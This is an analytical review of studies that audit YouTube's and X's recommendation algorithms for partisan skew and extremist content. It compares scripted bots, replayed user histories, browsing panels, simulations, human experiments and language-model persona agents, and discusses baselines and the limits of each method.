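Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 scripted browsers. None was logged in, so YouTube could personalise only through cookies. Each browser watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five groups between very left and very right. To place a video in a group, the researchers looked at who had tweeted about it and counted the well-known partisan accounts those people followed:

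slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of right-wing accounts and L is the number of left-wing ones. If the people tweeting a video follow 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing accounts, its slant is 0.5, which counts as right. A slant of 0.6 or more counts as very right.

After training, the first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Among the first eight videos, the shares were 48.0% and 33.6%. The training affected YouTube's recommendations, though they also included some videos from the opposite political side.

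Each account then opened a seed video and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the corresponding average on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These shifts are statistically significant but tiny. The averages include only videos already beyond 0.6 or −0.6, so they can't show whether an account moved from right to very right.

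The share of very-right videos is a better measure of that. For very-right accounts, it was 1.7 times its starting value after one step and about 1.4 times after 20. The share was highest at the first step, so it did not escalate steadily, although Haroon and colleagues describe this as an increase deeper in the trail. There was no lasting increase for the very-left accounts.

The researchers also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had labelled as, for example, alt-right, conspiracy or QAnon. These "problematic" channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which the share declined. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of accounts got at least one such recommendation. The figure was 40% for very-right accounts and 32% for left and centre ones. A low rate per recommendation can produce a high rate per account because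 each account gets many recommendations. If an account gets one recommendation at each of 20 steps, and each has an independent 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

"Problematic" is a broad label here, since the list also includes channels classed as socialist or religious conservative. The accounts accepted every recommendation, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what would happen if users did the same. They think YouTube is unlikely to steer the average user to more extreme content.

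In *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) asked how fast recommendations change when an account's viewing changes. They created 360 Google accounts, each with its own phone number, and ran them on 36 identical phones. Each account watched 30 videos from one of six political classes and then 30 from a newly assigned class. For its last 30 videos, it watched whichever one was at the top of its homepage. After every video, the researchers recorded the first 20 homepage recommendations.

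An account counted as having escaped its old class once the new class had a larger share of its recommendations and kept it for the rest of the stage. Accounts trained on far-left videos needed 29 far-right videos to switch, while accounts trained on far-right videos needed two far-left ones. Accounts trained on right-wing videos switched to the left after one video, but accounts trained on left-wing videos had not switched to the right after 30. In the final stage, recommendations mostly moved towards the centre and away from both extremes, more strongly from the far right than from the far left.

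Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the recommender leans left, but some of the asymmetry they found could come from a tendency to recommend popular entertainment, regardless of its politics. Their Left class includes late-night talk shows, and many of the videos recommended to left-wing accounts were entertainment or comedy. They compared the recommendations with the mix of classes among 11.5 million labelled videos, but this corrects for how many videos each class has, not for how popular those videos are.

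Popularity can't explain the gap between the extremes, because the far-right class had more videos and more views than the far-left one. The researchers repeated that comparison six months later and again found a difference. To test whether YouTube was avoiding misinformation, they also matched titles and transcripts with headlines that fact-checkers had rejected. Only about 0.05% of videos matched, and the proportions were similar across classes. But a video can be extremist, or close to breaking YouTube's rules, without repeating a debunked headline, so YouTube's 2019 changes remain a possible cause.

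### Bots that replay a real person's history

Neither of these audits shows what a person with the same history would have watched. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used real histories to make that comparison. The data came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers drew 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos from 4,583 panel members who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos.

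Only 1.12% of these stretches belonged to the group with heavy far-right viewing, while 66% were almost entirely centrist. A random sample would have contained very few far-right viewers, so the researchers oversampled them, choosing 93 far-right histories (35 with low, 41 with medium and 17 with high far-right viewing) and 32 centrist ones.

For each history, they started four logged-in bots on accounts with cleared histories. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, with watch times and pauses in proportion to the person's own. YouTube therefore had the same viewing record for each. For the next 60 videos, the bots separated:

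- The control bot continued with the videos the person really watched.
- The up-next bot always played the first video in the sidebar, the list of recommendations beside the current video.
- The random-sidebar bot picked any of the top 30 videos there.
- The random-homepage bot picked any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers ran each set of four about 2.6 times on average, because identical accounts can get different recommendations. They then calculated

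gap = partisan score of the control bot's videos − partisan score of a rule-following bot's videos

The score is zero for an average channel and higher for channels further right, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Channels above 0.16 count as far right. A positive gap means the person's own path lay further right than that of a bot that only followed recommendations.

| Rule | Constant in the regression (95% interval) | Added to the gap by each far-right video among the first 60 |
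|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.002 |

The gap was small for centrists and large for heavy far-right viewers. If one person watched 30 more far-right videos than another among their first 60, the regression predicts an up-next gap that is 30 × 0.003 = 0.09 larger, a little over one standard deviation. The constants are harder to interpret because they may not describe the average user. If the researchers entered the video counts as plain numbers, the constant describes a history with no centre, right or far-right videos.

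The gap did not change with the number of steps, so the bots' viewing didn't become steadily more or less partisan. The gap widened when the person had watched two to four far-right videos just before the bots separated. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret such bursts as a change in what the person wants, since YouTube did not recommend equally partisan videos in response. The main result also held for far-left viewers and, for the 17 heaviest far-right histories, when the bots subscribed to the person's favourite channels.

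In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90 centrist videos, and their number declined more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

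Replaying real histories avoids much of the problem of unrealistic behaviour for the first 60 videos, but from the 61st on, three of the four bots follow ordinary scripts. The bots also watched for half as long as the person had, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and copied only desktop viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues do not believe the faster viewing mattered, but couldn't rule it out.

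A more important limit is that the control bot can't show what a person would have watched without a recommender, because it replays what they watched on a site full of recommendations, some of which they presumably clicked. Suppose that three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far right. The random bot plays one of them 10% of the time, while an enthusiast might pick one every time. The gap would be large and positive, and the researchers would describe the recommender as moderating, even though it had shown the enthusiast three far-right videos. The experiment is good evidence that following YouTube's recommendations blindly made heavy partisans' viewing milder, but weaker evidence that the recommender did so for the partisans themselves, who don't choose blindly.

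### What people watched

To find out how people choose, researchers need a record of both the recommendations people saw and the ones they followed. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) collected such a record from 1,181 Americans for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. The participants installed a browser extension that logged their browsing and saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened, for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with high levels of racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

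They classified channels as mainstream, alternative (roughly what other studies call anti-woke), extremist or other. Of all participants, 15.4% watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% at least one from an extremist channel. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, using four conditions that they applied one after another.

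| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

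Recommendations for extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream and other videos, but they made up 41.1% of the recommendations beside videos from extremist channels. The recommender therefore recommended a good deal of extreme material to people already watching it, which the control bot in the replay experiment could not show.

People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel made up 84.7% of views of extremist videos. This suggests that most viewers had sought out the material, but the recording began in July 2020, so it can't show how they came to subscribe. Chen and colleagues point out that some may have found the channels through recommendations before 2019. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube. The figure for all other kinds of channel was also above 40%, so external links are less distinctive of extreme content than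 the paper's title suggests.

### The amplification paradox

Scripts that followed recommendations found more problematic channels, but few people reached them that way. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people's consumption of it. They use a simulation to show that both observations can be true of the same recommender.

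It has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 videos. There are 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right videos. Each user attaches a utility to every video, meaning how much they value watching it, and the utility of the extreme videos is concentrated among few users. The recommender knows only who has watched what. To score a video for a user, it finds the ten users with the most similar records and calculates

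score = total similarity of those who watched the video / total similarity of all ten

In a simplified example with only two such users, whose similarities are 0.6 and 0.2, a video that only the first has watched scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The recommender then offers each user 20 videos they haven't seen.

The researchers first let all users choose videos by utility, about 60 times each, to fill the recommender's records. They then took one user at a time, replaced that user's record with a single video and let the user start again. In one version, the user picked at random from the 20 recommendations, like a script that follows them blindly. In the other, the chance of picking a video was proportional to its utility.

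Blind users drifted towards the extremes wherever they started. When they started from a far-right video, far-right videos made up roughly 13% of their recommendations at the first step and 17% at the twentieth, compared with 12.5% of the catalogue. A likely reason is that fans of a small topic have all watched many of the same few videos, so once an account resembles theirs, the recommender suggests more of those videos.

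Among users who chose by utility, by contrast, centrists rarely got or chose extreme videos. Those who started with a far-right video didn't choose such videos much more often than blind users did, and chose them less often than the simulation's baseline. This baseline, relative utility, is the share a topic would have if the user picked from the entire catalogue in proportion to utility.

An example with invented utilities shows how the measures differ. Three users see the same 20 recommended videos, two of which are far right. A blind user picks a far-right video 10% of the time. A centrist who values them a hundredth as much as the others picks one 0.02 / 18.02 ≈ 0.1% of the time. A fan who values them twice as much as the others picks one 4 / 22 ≈ 18% of the time. But the fan would pick a far-right video from the whole catalogue 150 / 675 ≈ 22% of the time, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues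 would say that the recommender "deamplifies" far-right videos for this fan.

The baseline matters a great deal here. Nobody can choose from all of YouTube without help, and a fan who had to search for every video might well watch fewer far-right ones than the recommender now offers. A chronological feed, the baseline in the Twitter studies, is at least an alternative that people can use.

The simulation also assumes that users' preferences never change. Radicalisation is a change in preferences, so the model can't show whether recommendations cause it. The researchers did not test other parameter values. They fairly compare their work to an "existence proof". It shows that a simple recommender can produce both patterns, but not that YouTube's does so for this reason. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so they expect the same patterns for any niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry.

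The replay experiment tests only part of this explanation. Its rule-following bots did not become more partisan with each step, whereas the simulation's blind users drifted to both extremes. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues averaged a score that is negative on the left and positive on the right, so the average would have stayed near zero if a centrist's bots had drifted equally in both directions.

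### People on a YouTube-like site

Testing the last assumption, that preferences stay fixed, requires experiments with people. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looks like YouTube and manipulated the recommendations shown to nearly 9,000 participants in four studies between 2021 and 2024.

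The first study was about gun control, and the other three were about the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched a seed video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations taken from YouTube's own network. For one group, two recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed. The other group had a slanted feed, in which three agreed and one disagreed. Participants answered questions about the policy roughly a week before watching and again immediately after, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

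The slanted feed changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced feed, it raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes barely moved, with two exceptions, both in the third study, where the slanted feed made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

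The fourth study tested rabbit holes directly. Its 1,032 participants had no choice of videos and watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with the constant ones. Moderates' attitudes did differ modestly depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the studies could detect some persuasion.

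Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues note that this is long for a persuasion experiment, but we can learn little from it about the effects of months of viewing. The recommendations weren't personalised, and the two topics were ordinary policy disputes. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided the subjects that most worry critics, such as white nationalism. The result is evidence against the claim that a slanted feed quickly shifts many people's opinions.

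Liu and colleagues also describe an intermediate design by Brown and colleagues. Real users logged in to their own accounts, so the histories were real, but they followed a fixed rule for clicking on recommendations, such as always taking the second. The recommendations correlated modestly with users' ideology and leaned centre-right for everybody.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Whose behaviour | Outcome | Baseline | Date |
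|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | Scripts trained on one ideology | Slant and problematic channels | Start of the trail; other groups of scripts | Submitted August 2022 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Scripts that switch ideology | Political class of homepage videos | Scripts switching the other way | December 2022 to January 2023 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Replayed histories, then rules | Partisan score of videos watched | The same person's real path | Histories 2021–22, bots early 2023 |
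| Chen and colleagues | Participants' own | Extreme videos watched, and how people reached them | Other channel types; non-subscribers | July to December 2020 |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Simulated users | Topics recommended and chosen | Choice from the whole catalogue | Published 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | Participants on a test site | Videos chosen and attitudes | A balanced feed | June 2021 to May 2024 |

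Several findings that seem to contradict each other are compatible because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues found that problematic recommendations doubled along a trail of recommendations, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that following recommendations made viewing milder. Both would be correct if, for example, far-right videos rose from 1.2% to 2.5% of what a bot watched but made up 20% of what the person it copied watched.

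The 36.1% of scripts that got a problematic recommendation and the 3.0% of participants who went down a rabbit hole also measure different things. The first figure is based on recommendations shown and the second on recommendations followed under strict conditions, and the two studies used different lists of channels. Similarly, far-right accounts needed only one or two videos to escape in the 360-account study, but about 30 for the sidebar in the replay experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues counted an account as having escaped when the new class of videos overtook the old one, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues waited until the recommendations looked like a centrist's.

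The studies conflict on political direction. Among the 100,000 scripts, those trained on centrist videos had a right or very-right video at the top of the homepage 44% of the time. Scripts trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos also got mostly right-leaning recommendations. But of the political recommendations that new accounts on phones received, 42% were left and 6% right. The studies differ in labels, training videos, devices and login, and any of these could explain the conflict. Labelling one set of recommendations by both methods would at least show how much the labels matter. Until somebody does this, neither "YouTube leans left" nor "YouTube leans right" is safe to repeat as a general finding.

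The results for the homepage also differ. Haroon and colleagues found that the homepage matched an account's ideology more closely than the up-next recommendations did, but in the replay experiment it was milder than the sidebar. The difference probably comes from the accounts' watch histories. In the replay experiment, the length of the far-right history affected the homepage but not the sidebar, which suggests that the homepage depends more on an account's whole history. Unlike most people, a script trained on 100 political videos has nothing else in its history. If this is right, one-topic scripts exaggerate how partisan people's recommendations are, more so on the homepage than in the sidebar.

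### The few people at risk

Defenders of scripted audits can reply that the studies of real users measure what happens to most people, who were never at risk. Chen and colleagues accept part of this. They call their figures a lower bound and write that very low rates may still expose large numbers of vulnerable people to harm. In their data, 1.0% of participants (95% interval 0.3% to 1.8%) followed a recommendation to an extremist channel under all four conditions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active users in the United States at over 250 million. If the rate applied to all of them, that would be 2.5 million people (750,000 to 4.5 million), though many of them may have watched one video and left.

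Averages can hide such a minority. The smallest change Liu and colleagues could reliably detect on their attitude scale was 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. If 1% of a group moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved, the group's average would change by only 0.01, and the experiment would probably not detect it. The replay experiment could also miss a small minority of centrists. If YouTube led one centrist history in 100 to the far right, a sample of 32 would contain no such history 72% of the time.

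The reply is much weaker for people who already watch a lot of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled these viewers, and the rule-following bots' viewing was milder than theirs by a wider margin than for any other group. It is still unclear whether recommendations help such viewers find more of this content when they choose for themselves, and whether recommendations draw in new viewers. Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views* that YouTube is still "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

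Scripts that blindly follow recommendations also imitate some viewers reasonably well. Yesilada and Lewandowsky point out that YouTube plays the next recommended video automatically unless the user turns this off. A viewer who falls asleep with autoplay on behaves like a script that always plays the up-next video. It is unclear how common this is. Even the share of viewing that comes from recommendations of any kind is uncertain, with published figures ranging from the 30% that Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite to the 70% that YouTube has given.

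Scripts let an auditor create thousands of accounts for a type of person whom a survey would hardly ever reach, but the accounts have to resemble that type. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that earlier audits assumed far higher concentrations of extreme content than any real user consumes. A history of 100 very-right videos in a row is one example. Scripts can show which videos a vulnerable person would be offered, but not how those videos would affect them, because a script can't be persuaded.

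An audit of this minority could use the viewing histories of people who later started watching extreme channels, ending each history just before that point. Bots would replay these histories and then choose among the recommendations with the probabilities seen in browsing data like Chen's, instead of always taking the top one. For comparison, other bots would replay the histories of similar people who never started watching such channels. If the first group of bots got more extreme recommendations before watching any extreme videos, the recommender would be a plausible cause of the people's later viewing. If both groups got the same recommendations, the difference in later viewing would more likely come from the people themselves or from what they had seen elsewhere.

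## Language-model agents as simulated users on X

Bots that replay a person's history need a rule for choosing actions when the history runs out, and a language model can serve as that rule. The auditor describes a person in a prompt and gives the model one post at a time, and software carries out the action the model selects.

Morosini and colleagues ran agents of this kind on X, formerly Twitter, from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Other researchers have recorded real users' feeds on X, so some of the agents' results can be checked against those recordings.

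### How the agents choose

For each persona, the researchers prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a person of a given age, gender, city, race, education and political type. The political types come from the Pew Research Center, which sorts Americans into nine groups, from Faith and Flag Conservatives to the Progressive Left. The researchers drew 14 personas at random, using census and survey figures, and planned 80 accounts for each, or 1,120 in all. Problems with account verification reduced this to 826 accounts, which ran for 13 days on average and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

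Before the experiment, the model picked accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. Each account was then scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each. Four sessions used the For You feed, which X ranks and which includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The other four used the Following feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. For every post, the model received the author, the text and the numbers of likes, retweets and replies. It had to repeat the post, explain its reaction and then choose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. The prompt included an instruction to take one of the first three actions at least once every five posts.

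Suppose an agent with a conservative persona sees a post about border policy and chooses to read the replies. The software opens the thread, shows the model up to five replies in the same way as the post, and returns to the feed. X now has a record that the account opened the thread.

The researchers sent the model each post in a separate request, with no record of earlier ones, and set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. An agent therefore behaves like a deterministic script with a complicated rule, reacting to a given post in almost the same way on its last day as on its first. A person might skip an angry post after reading ten others, but the agent's reaction can't depend on the posts that came before.

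The agents read the replies to 57.1% of posts, ignored 37.1% and liked 5.8%. They followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions.

### What X showed the agents

Morosini and colleagues calculated amplification by comparing the share of each kind of post in an account's two feeds, with the chronological Following feed as the baseline. They counted a post as polarising if it set social or political groups against each other in a moral conflict, and an author as high-reach if they had more followers than the median author in the sample.

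| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all personas (95% interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
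| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By high-reach authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts rose by a larger percentage than political posts, from 3.9 to about 5.4 per hundred, but political posts rose more in absolute terms, from 38.0 to about 43.4 per hundred.

The starting shares also matter when comparing left-leaning and right-leaning personas. If toxic posts rose from 2% to 3.6% for left-leaning personas and fell from 6% to 5.8% for right-leaning ones, the amplification figures would be close to those in the table, but the right-leaning personas would still see more toxic posts. The paper gives amplification figures for each group but not each group's starting share.

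Eight personas lean left and six lean right. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the personas, which tends to make intervals too narrow when there are so few. The average over all personas also isn't an estimate for American users. Four of the 14 belong to the Outsider Left, a group that makes up 10% of the public. None belongs to the Stressed Sideliners, who make up 15% of adults and are mostly disengaged from politics. Reweighting can correct for the excess of Outsider Left personas but not for the missing Stressed Sideliners, because the sample has no personas from that group to weight.

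All the accounts were new, and some results changed within the first week. On the first day, the For You feed contained 21.7% fewer left-leaning posts and 48.4% more polarising posts than the Following feed. Over the whole first week, it contained 6.2% fewer and 32.8% more. These figures hardly changed over longer periods, which Morosini and colleagues took as a sign that the accounts had reached a steady state. But the later figures include the first week's data, and half of the accounts ran for 12 days or less. The figures for two weeks and for the full period are therefore based on nearly the same observations, and they provide little evidence about accounts that are several years old.

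### Changing one visible signal

The second part of the experiment measured the response defined earlier, with the persona prompt as the fixed behaviour rule. The outcome Y is the share of a given kind of post in an account's For You feed minus its share in the Following feed on the same day. If toxic posts make up 5% of the For You feed and 4% of the Following feed, Y is 1 percentage point. If Y is 2 points for otherwise identical accounts with an older stated age, the response to age is 1 point.

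The researchers randomly divided each persona's accounts into four groups. In the baseline group, everything X could see matched the persona. In each of the others, they changed one signal: the US state of the IP address, the date of birth, or the gender suggested by the display name. The prompt stayed the same, and the model never saw the changed signal. All four groups reacted to a similar share of posts, between 62.5% and 63.7%.

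On average across personas, the signals had little effect. Two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level. An older stated age increased Y for toxic posts by 0.80 points (95% interval 0.02 to 1.58), and a more urban location reduced Y for polarising posts by 1.60 points (0.23 to 2.97). These effects are large compared with the average values of Y, which were 1.15 points for toxic posts and 4.18 for polarising posts. But neither is significant after correcting for 18 tests.

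Separate estimates for 14 personas, three comparisons and six kinds of post gave 252 effects. Of these, 26 were significant, some positive and some negative, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For all six kinds of post, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect for any persona. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the signals but in different directions for different personas. They rightly call this analysis exploratory, because the three comparisons for each persona share one baseline group of about 15 accounts, so a single odd baseline group can produce several significant effects together. The joint tests allow for this, but they also rely on small groups.

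Subtracting the Following feed can also hide a response. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, which may depend on age or location. If X suggested more conservative accounts to users who appeared older, right-leaning posts would be more common in both feeds, and the subtraction would remove much of the difference.

### When the model's biases cancel

GPT-4o's biases are the same in all four groups, but they cancel only if they are additive, a condition that Morosini and colleagues state. An invented example shows why it matters. Let r be the share of posts whose replies an account reads, and let a be 1 for a stated age of 55 and 0 for 25. Suppose that

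toxic share in per cent = 3 + 4r + a × (1 − 2r)

The term 4r is an additive effect of behaviour. It is the same at both ages, so it disappears from the comparison. The term −2ar doesn't disappear, because it makes the effect of age depend on behaviour:

agent, r = 0.57: 5.14 − 5.28 = −0.14 points

person, r = 0.05: 4.1 − 3.2 = +0.9 points

The audit would correctly show that an older age slightly reduces toxic posts for the agent, but an older age would increase them for a person who seldom opens replies.

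The differences between personas suggest that X's response does depend on behaviour, but some of those differences may arise because the personas didn't all receive the same change of signal. One moved from Alabama to Illinois and another from Florida to Colorado, and some became older while others became younger. One was assigned a move within California, although the researchers could choose internet addresses only by state.

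An auditor could separate the two explanations by giving every persona the same change and running each at several activity levels. If the response to age is similar for accounts that react to 5%, 20% and 60% of posts, it is more likely to hold for people who rarely react. If the response shrinks or reverses as activity falls, the figure for the most active agents is a poor guide to ordinary users.

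The amplification figures are less protected from the language model's habits. Each account served as its own comparison, but its likes and clicks influenced what X put in its For You feed. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that these habits may have affected the size of the amplification.

### How closely agents match human behaviour

The agents liked 5.8% of the tweets they were shown, about ten times the rate of roughly 0.5% among the volunteers whose Twitter feeds Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recorded. The two studies may have counted displays differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Morosini and colleagues reply that their design doesn't require faithful imitation, only a fixed rule and behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation. This reasonably defends a response claim about the agents, but not a prevalence claim.

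Evidence that language models can imitate people comes largely from surveys and economic games. Morosini and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3, given demographic descriptions, approximated how opinions vary among Americans, but evidence about opinions may not apply to clicks. They also cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues which, according to its title, found that language models overestimate political homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who share their politics. An agent with this bias might like more posts from its own side than a real user would.

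*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against recorded behaviour on short-video apps. The researchers recorded two people watching 1,719 videos in 27 sessions. Software then analysed each person's habits, interviewed them about why they watched, skipped or liked certain videos, and turned the answers into a written persona. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, to predict each person's actions from the persona, video frames and sound. They trained it first to copy recorded actions, then rewarded it for predicting watch times close to the real ones. They tested it on the last 10% of the data.

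People commented on or shared only 0.3% of the videos, so the test concentrated on watch time. Zhao and colleagues measured the error relative to the average of the real time y and the predicted time p:

error = average of |y − p| / ((y + p) / 2)

It ranges from 0 to 2. If somebody watches for 10 seconds and the model predicts 5, the error is 5 / 7.5 ≈ 0.67.

| Agent | Relative error, person A | Error in seconds, person A | Relative error, person B | Error in seconds, person B |
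|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 1.161 | 6.69 | 1.357 | 19.09 |
| Persona prompt and both kinds of training | 0.617 | 5.10 | 0.860 | 19.08 |

If the relative error were the same for every video, a score of 0.617 would mean predictions were too long or too short by a factor of about 1.9, and a score of 0.860 would mean a factor of 2.5. Training clearly helped with person A, but for person B it reduced the error in seconds by only 0.01.

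The paper doesn't compare the agents with a constant guess. Person B's watch time per video had a median of 7.3 seconds and a mean of 21.9, and was never below 0.8, so always guessing 7.3 seconds would be wrong by between 14.6 and 21.1 seconds on average over all of B's videos. The trained agent's error of 19.08 seconds falls within that range, so the agent may have been no more accurate than the constant guess.

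Removing the written persona but keeping the training raised the relative error for person A only from 0.617 to 0.633, while removing the training but keeping the persona raised it to 1.161. Most of the improvement came from learning from the person's own behaviour rather than from the description. The agents on X had a description but no such training. They also used a larger, different model and chose actions instead of watch times, so the result may not apply to them. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a paragraph about someone's politics is enough to reproduce that person's clicks.

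Zhao and colleagues then used their two agents for an audit. On the Chinese video platform Bilibili, the variety of recommended topics fell by 20% for agent A and 40% for agent B over 800 videos. The audit had no control account that watched at random, so it is unclear how much of the fall was a response to the agents' tastes. In another test, each agent watched 400 videos and then reversed its preferences for another 400, skipping what it would have watched longest before. The researchers compared the topics recommended in the two halves on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no topic in common). On Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, the score was 0.29 for A and 0.11 for B. The two halves would have differed somewhat even without the reversal, and a control run would have shown by how much.

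### Comparing agents and scripts with people on X

Earlier scripted accounts on Twitter and X were mostly passive. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) built accounts to resemble users from different communities. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports that they found that ranking increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan ones.

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran 18 accounts around the 2022 midterm elections. Each account first followed one Senate candidate, then followed new accounts twice a day, chosen either from its friends' retweets or from Twitter's suggestions. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts around the 2024 election, in four equal groups that followed left-leaning sources, right-leaning sources, a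 balanced mix, or nobody.

Twitter's own experiment remains the largest source of evidence on real users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Up to 784 participants also let an extension save the first 100 posts from both feeds.

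| Study | Whose accounts | Date | Baseline | Political direction of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own experiment | Several million real users | Reported 2021 | Chronological feed, other users | Favoured the right in six of seven countries |
| Duskin and colleagues | 18 passive scripts | November 2022 | Chronological feed, same account | Small shift to the right |
| *Rabble-Rousers*, with data from Milli and colleagues | 376 real users, half on each side | February 2023 | Chronological feed, same user | Right-leaning accounts gained visibility |
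| Gauthier and colleagues | Real users with the extension | July to September 2023 | Chronological feed, same user | Conservative posts +19.9%, liberal posts +3.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | 120 passive scripts | October to November 2024 | Scripts with balanced follows | Each side saw more of its own; empty accounts leaned right |
| Morosini and colleagues | 826 language-model agents | November 2024 | Chronological feed, same account | Right-leaning posts +23.3%, no clear change for left-leaning ones |

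All five studies with a chronological baseline found a tilt to the right. They cover the platform under both owners, several ranking systems and three kinds of account, so the behaviour of scripts or agents is unlikely to explain the direction of the tilt.

Ye and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found that left-leaning accounts saw more posts from left-leaning authors, while the left-leaning agents got no extra left-leaning posts. Both findings can be true because the studies used different baselines. Suppose that left-leaning posts make up 20% of a left-leaning account's Following feed, 20% of its For You feed and 10% of a balanced account's For You feed. Amplification is then zero relative to the account's own Following feed, but 100% relative to the balanced account. Ye and colleagues used balanced accounts as the baseline because they studied only posts from accounts the user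 doesn't follow, and a chronological feed contains no such recommendations.

They also collected 500 to 700 posts per session and gave posts further down less weight, using a formula based on how views are distributed on TikTok and YouTube. For an account that follows nobody, about 70% of the weight falls on posts after the thirtieth, but half of the sessions recorded by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had ended by that point.

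#### How well the sizes agree

Right-leaning posts increased by similar amounts, 23.3% for the agents and 19.9% for real users about 16 months earlier, or about 3.5 and 2.9 percentage points. Other figures match less well. Political posts increased by 14.2% for the agents but by about 8% for real users. For left-leaning posts, the upper end of the agents' interval is 2.1%, just below the 3.1% found among real users.

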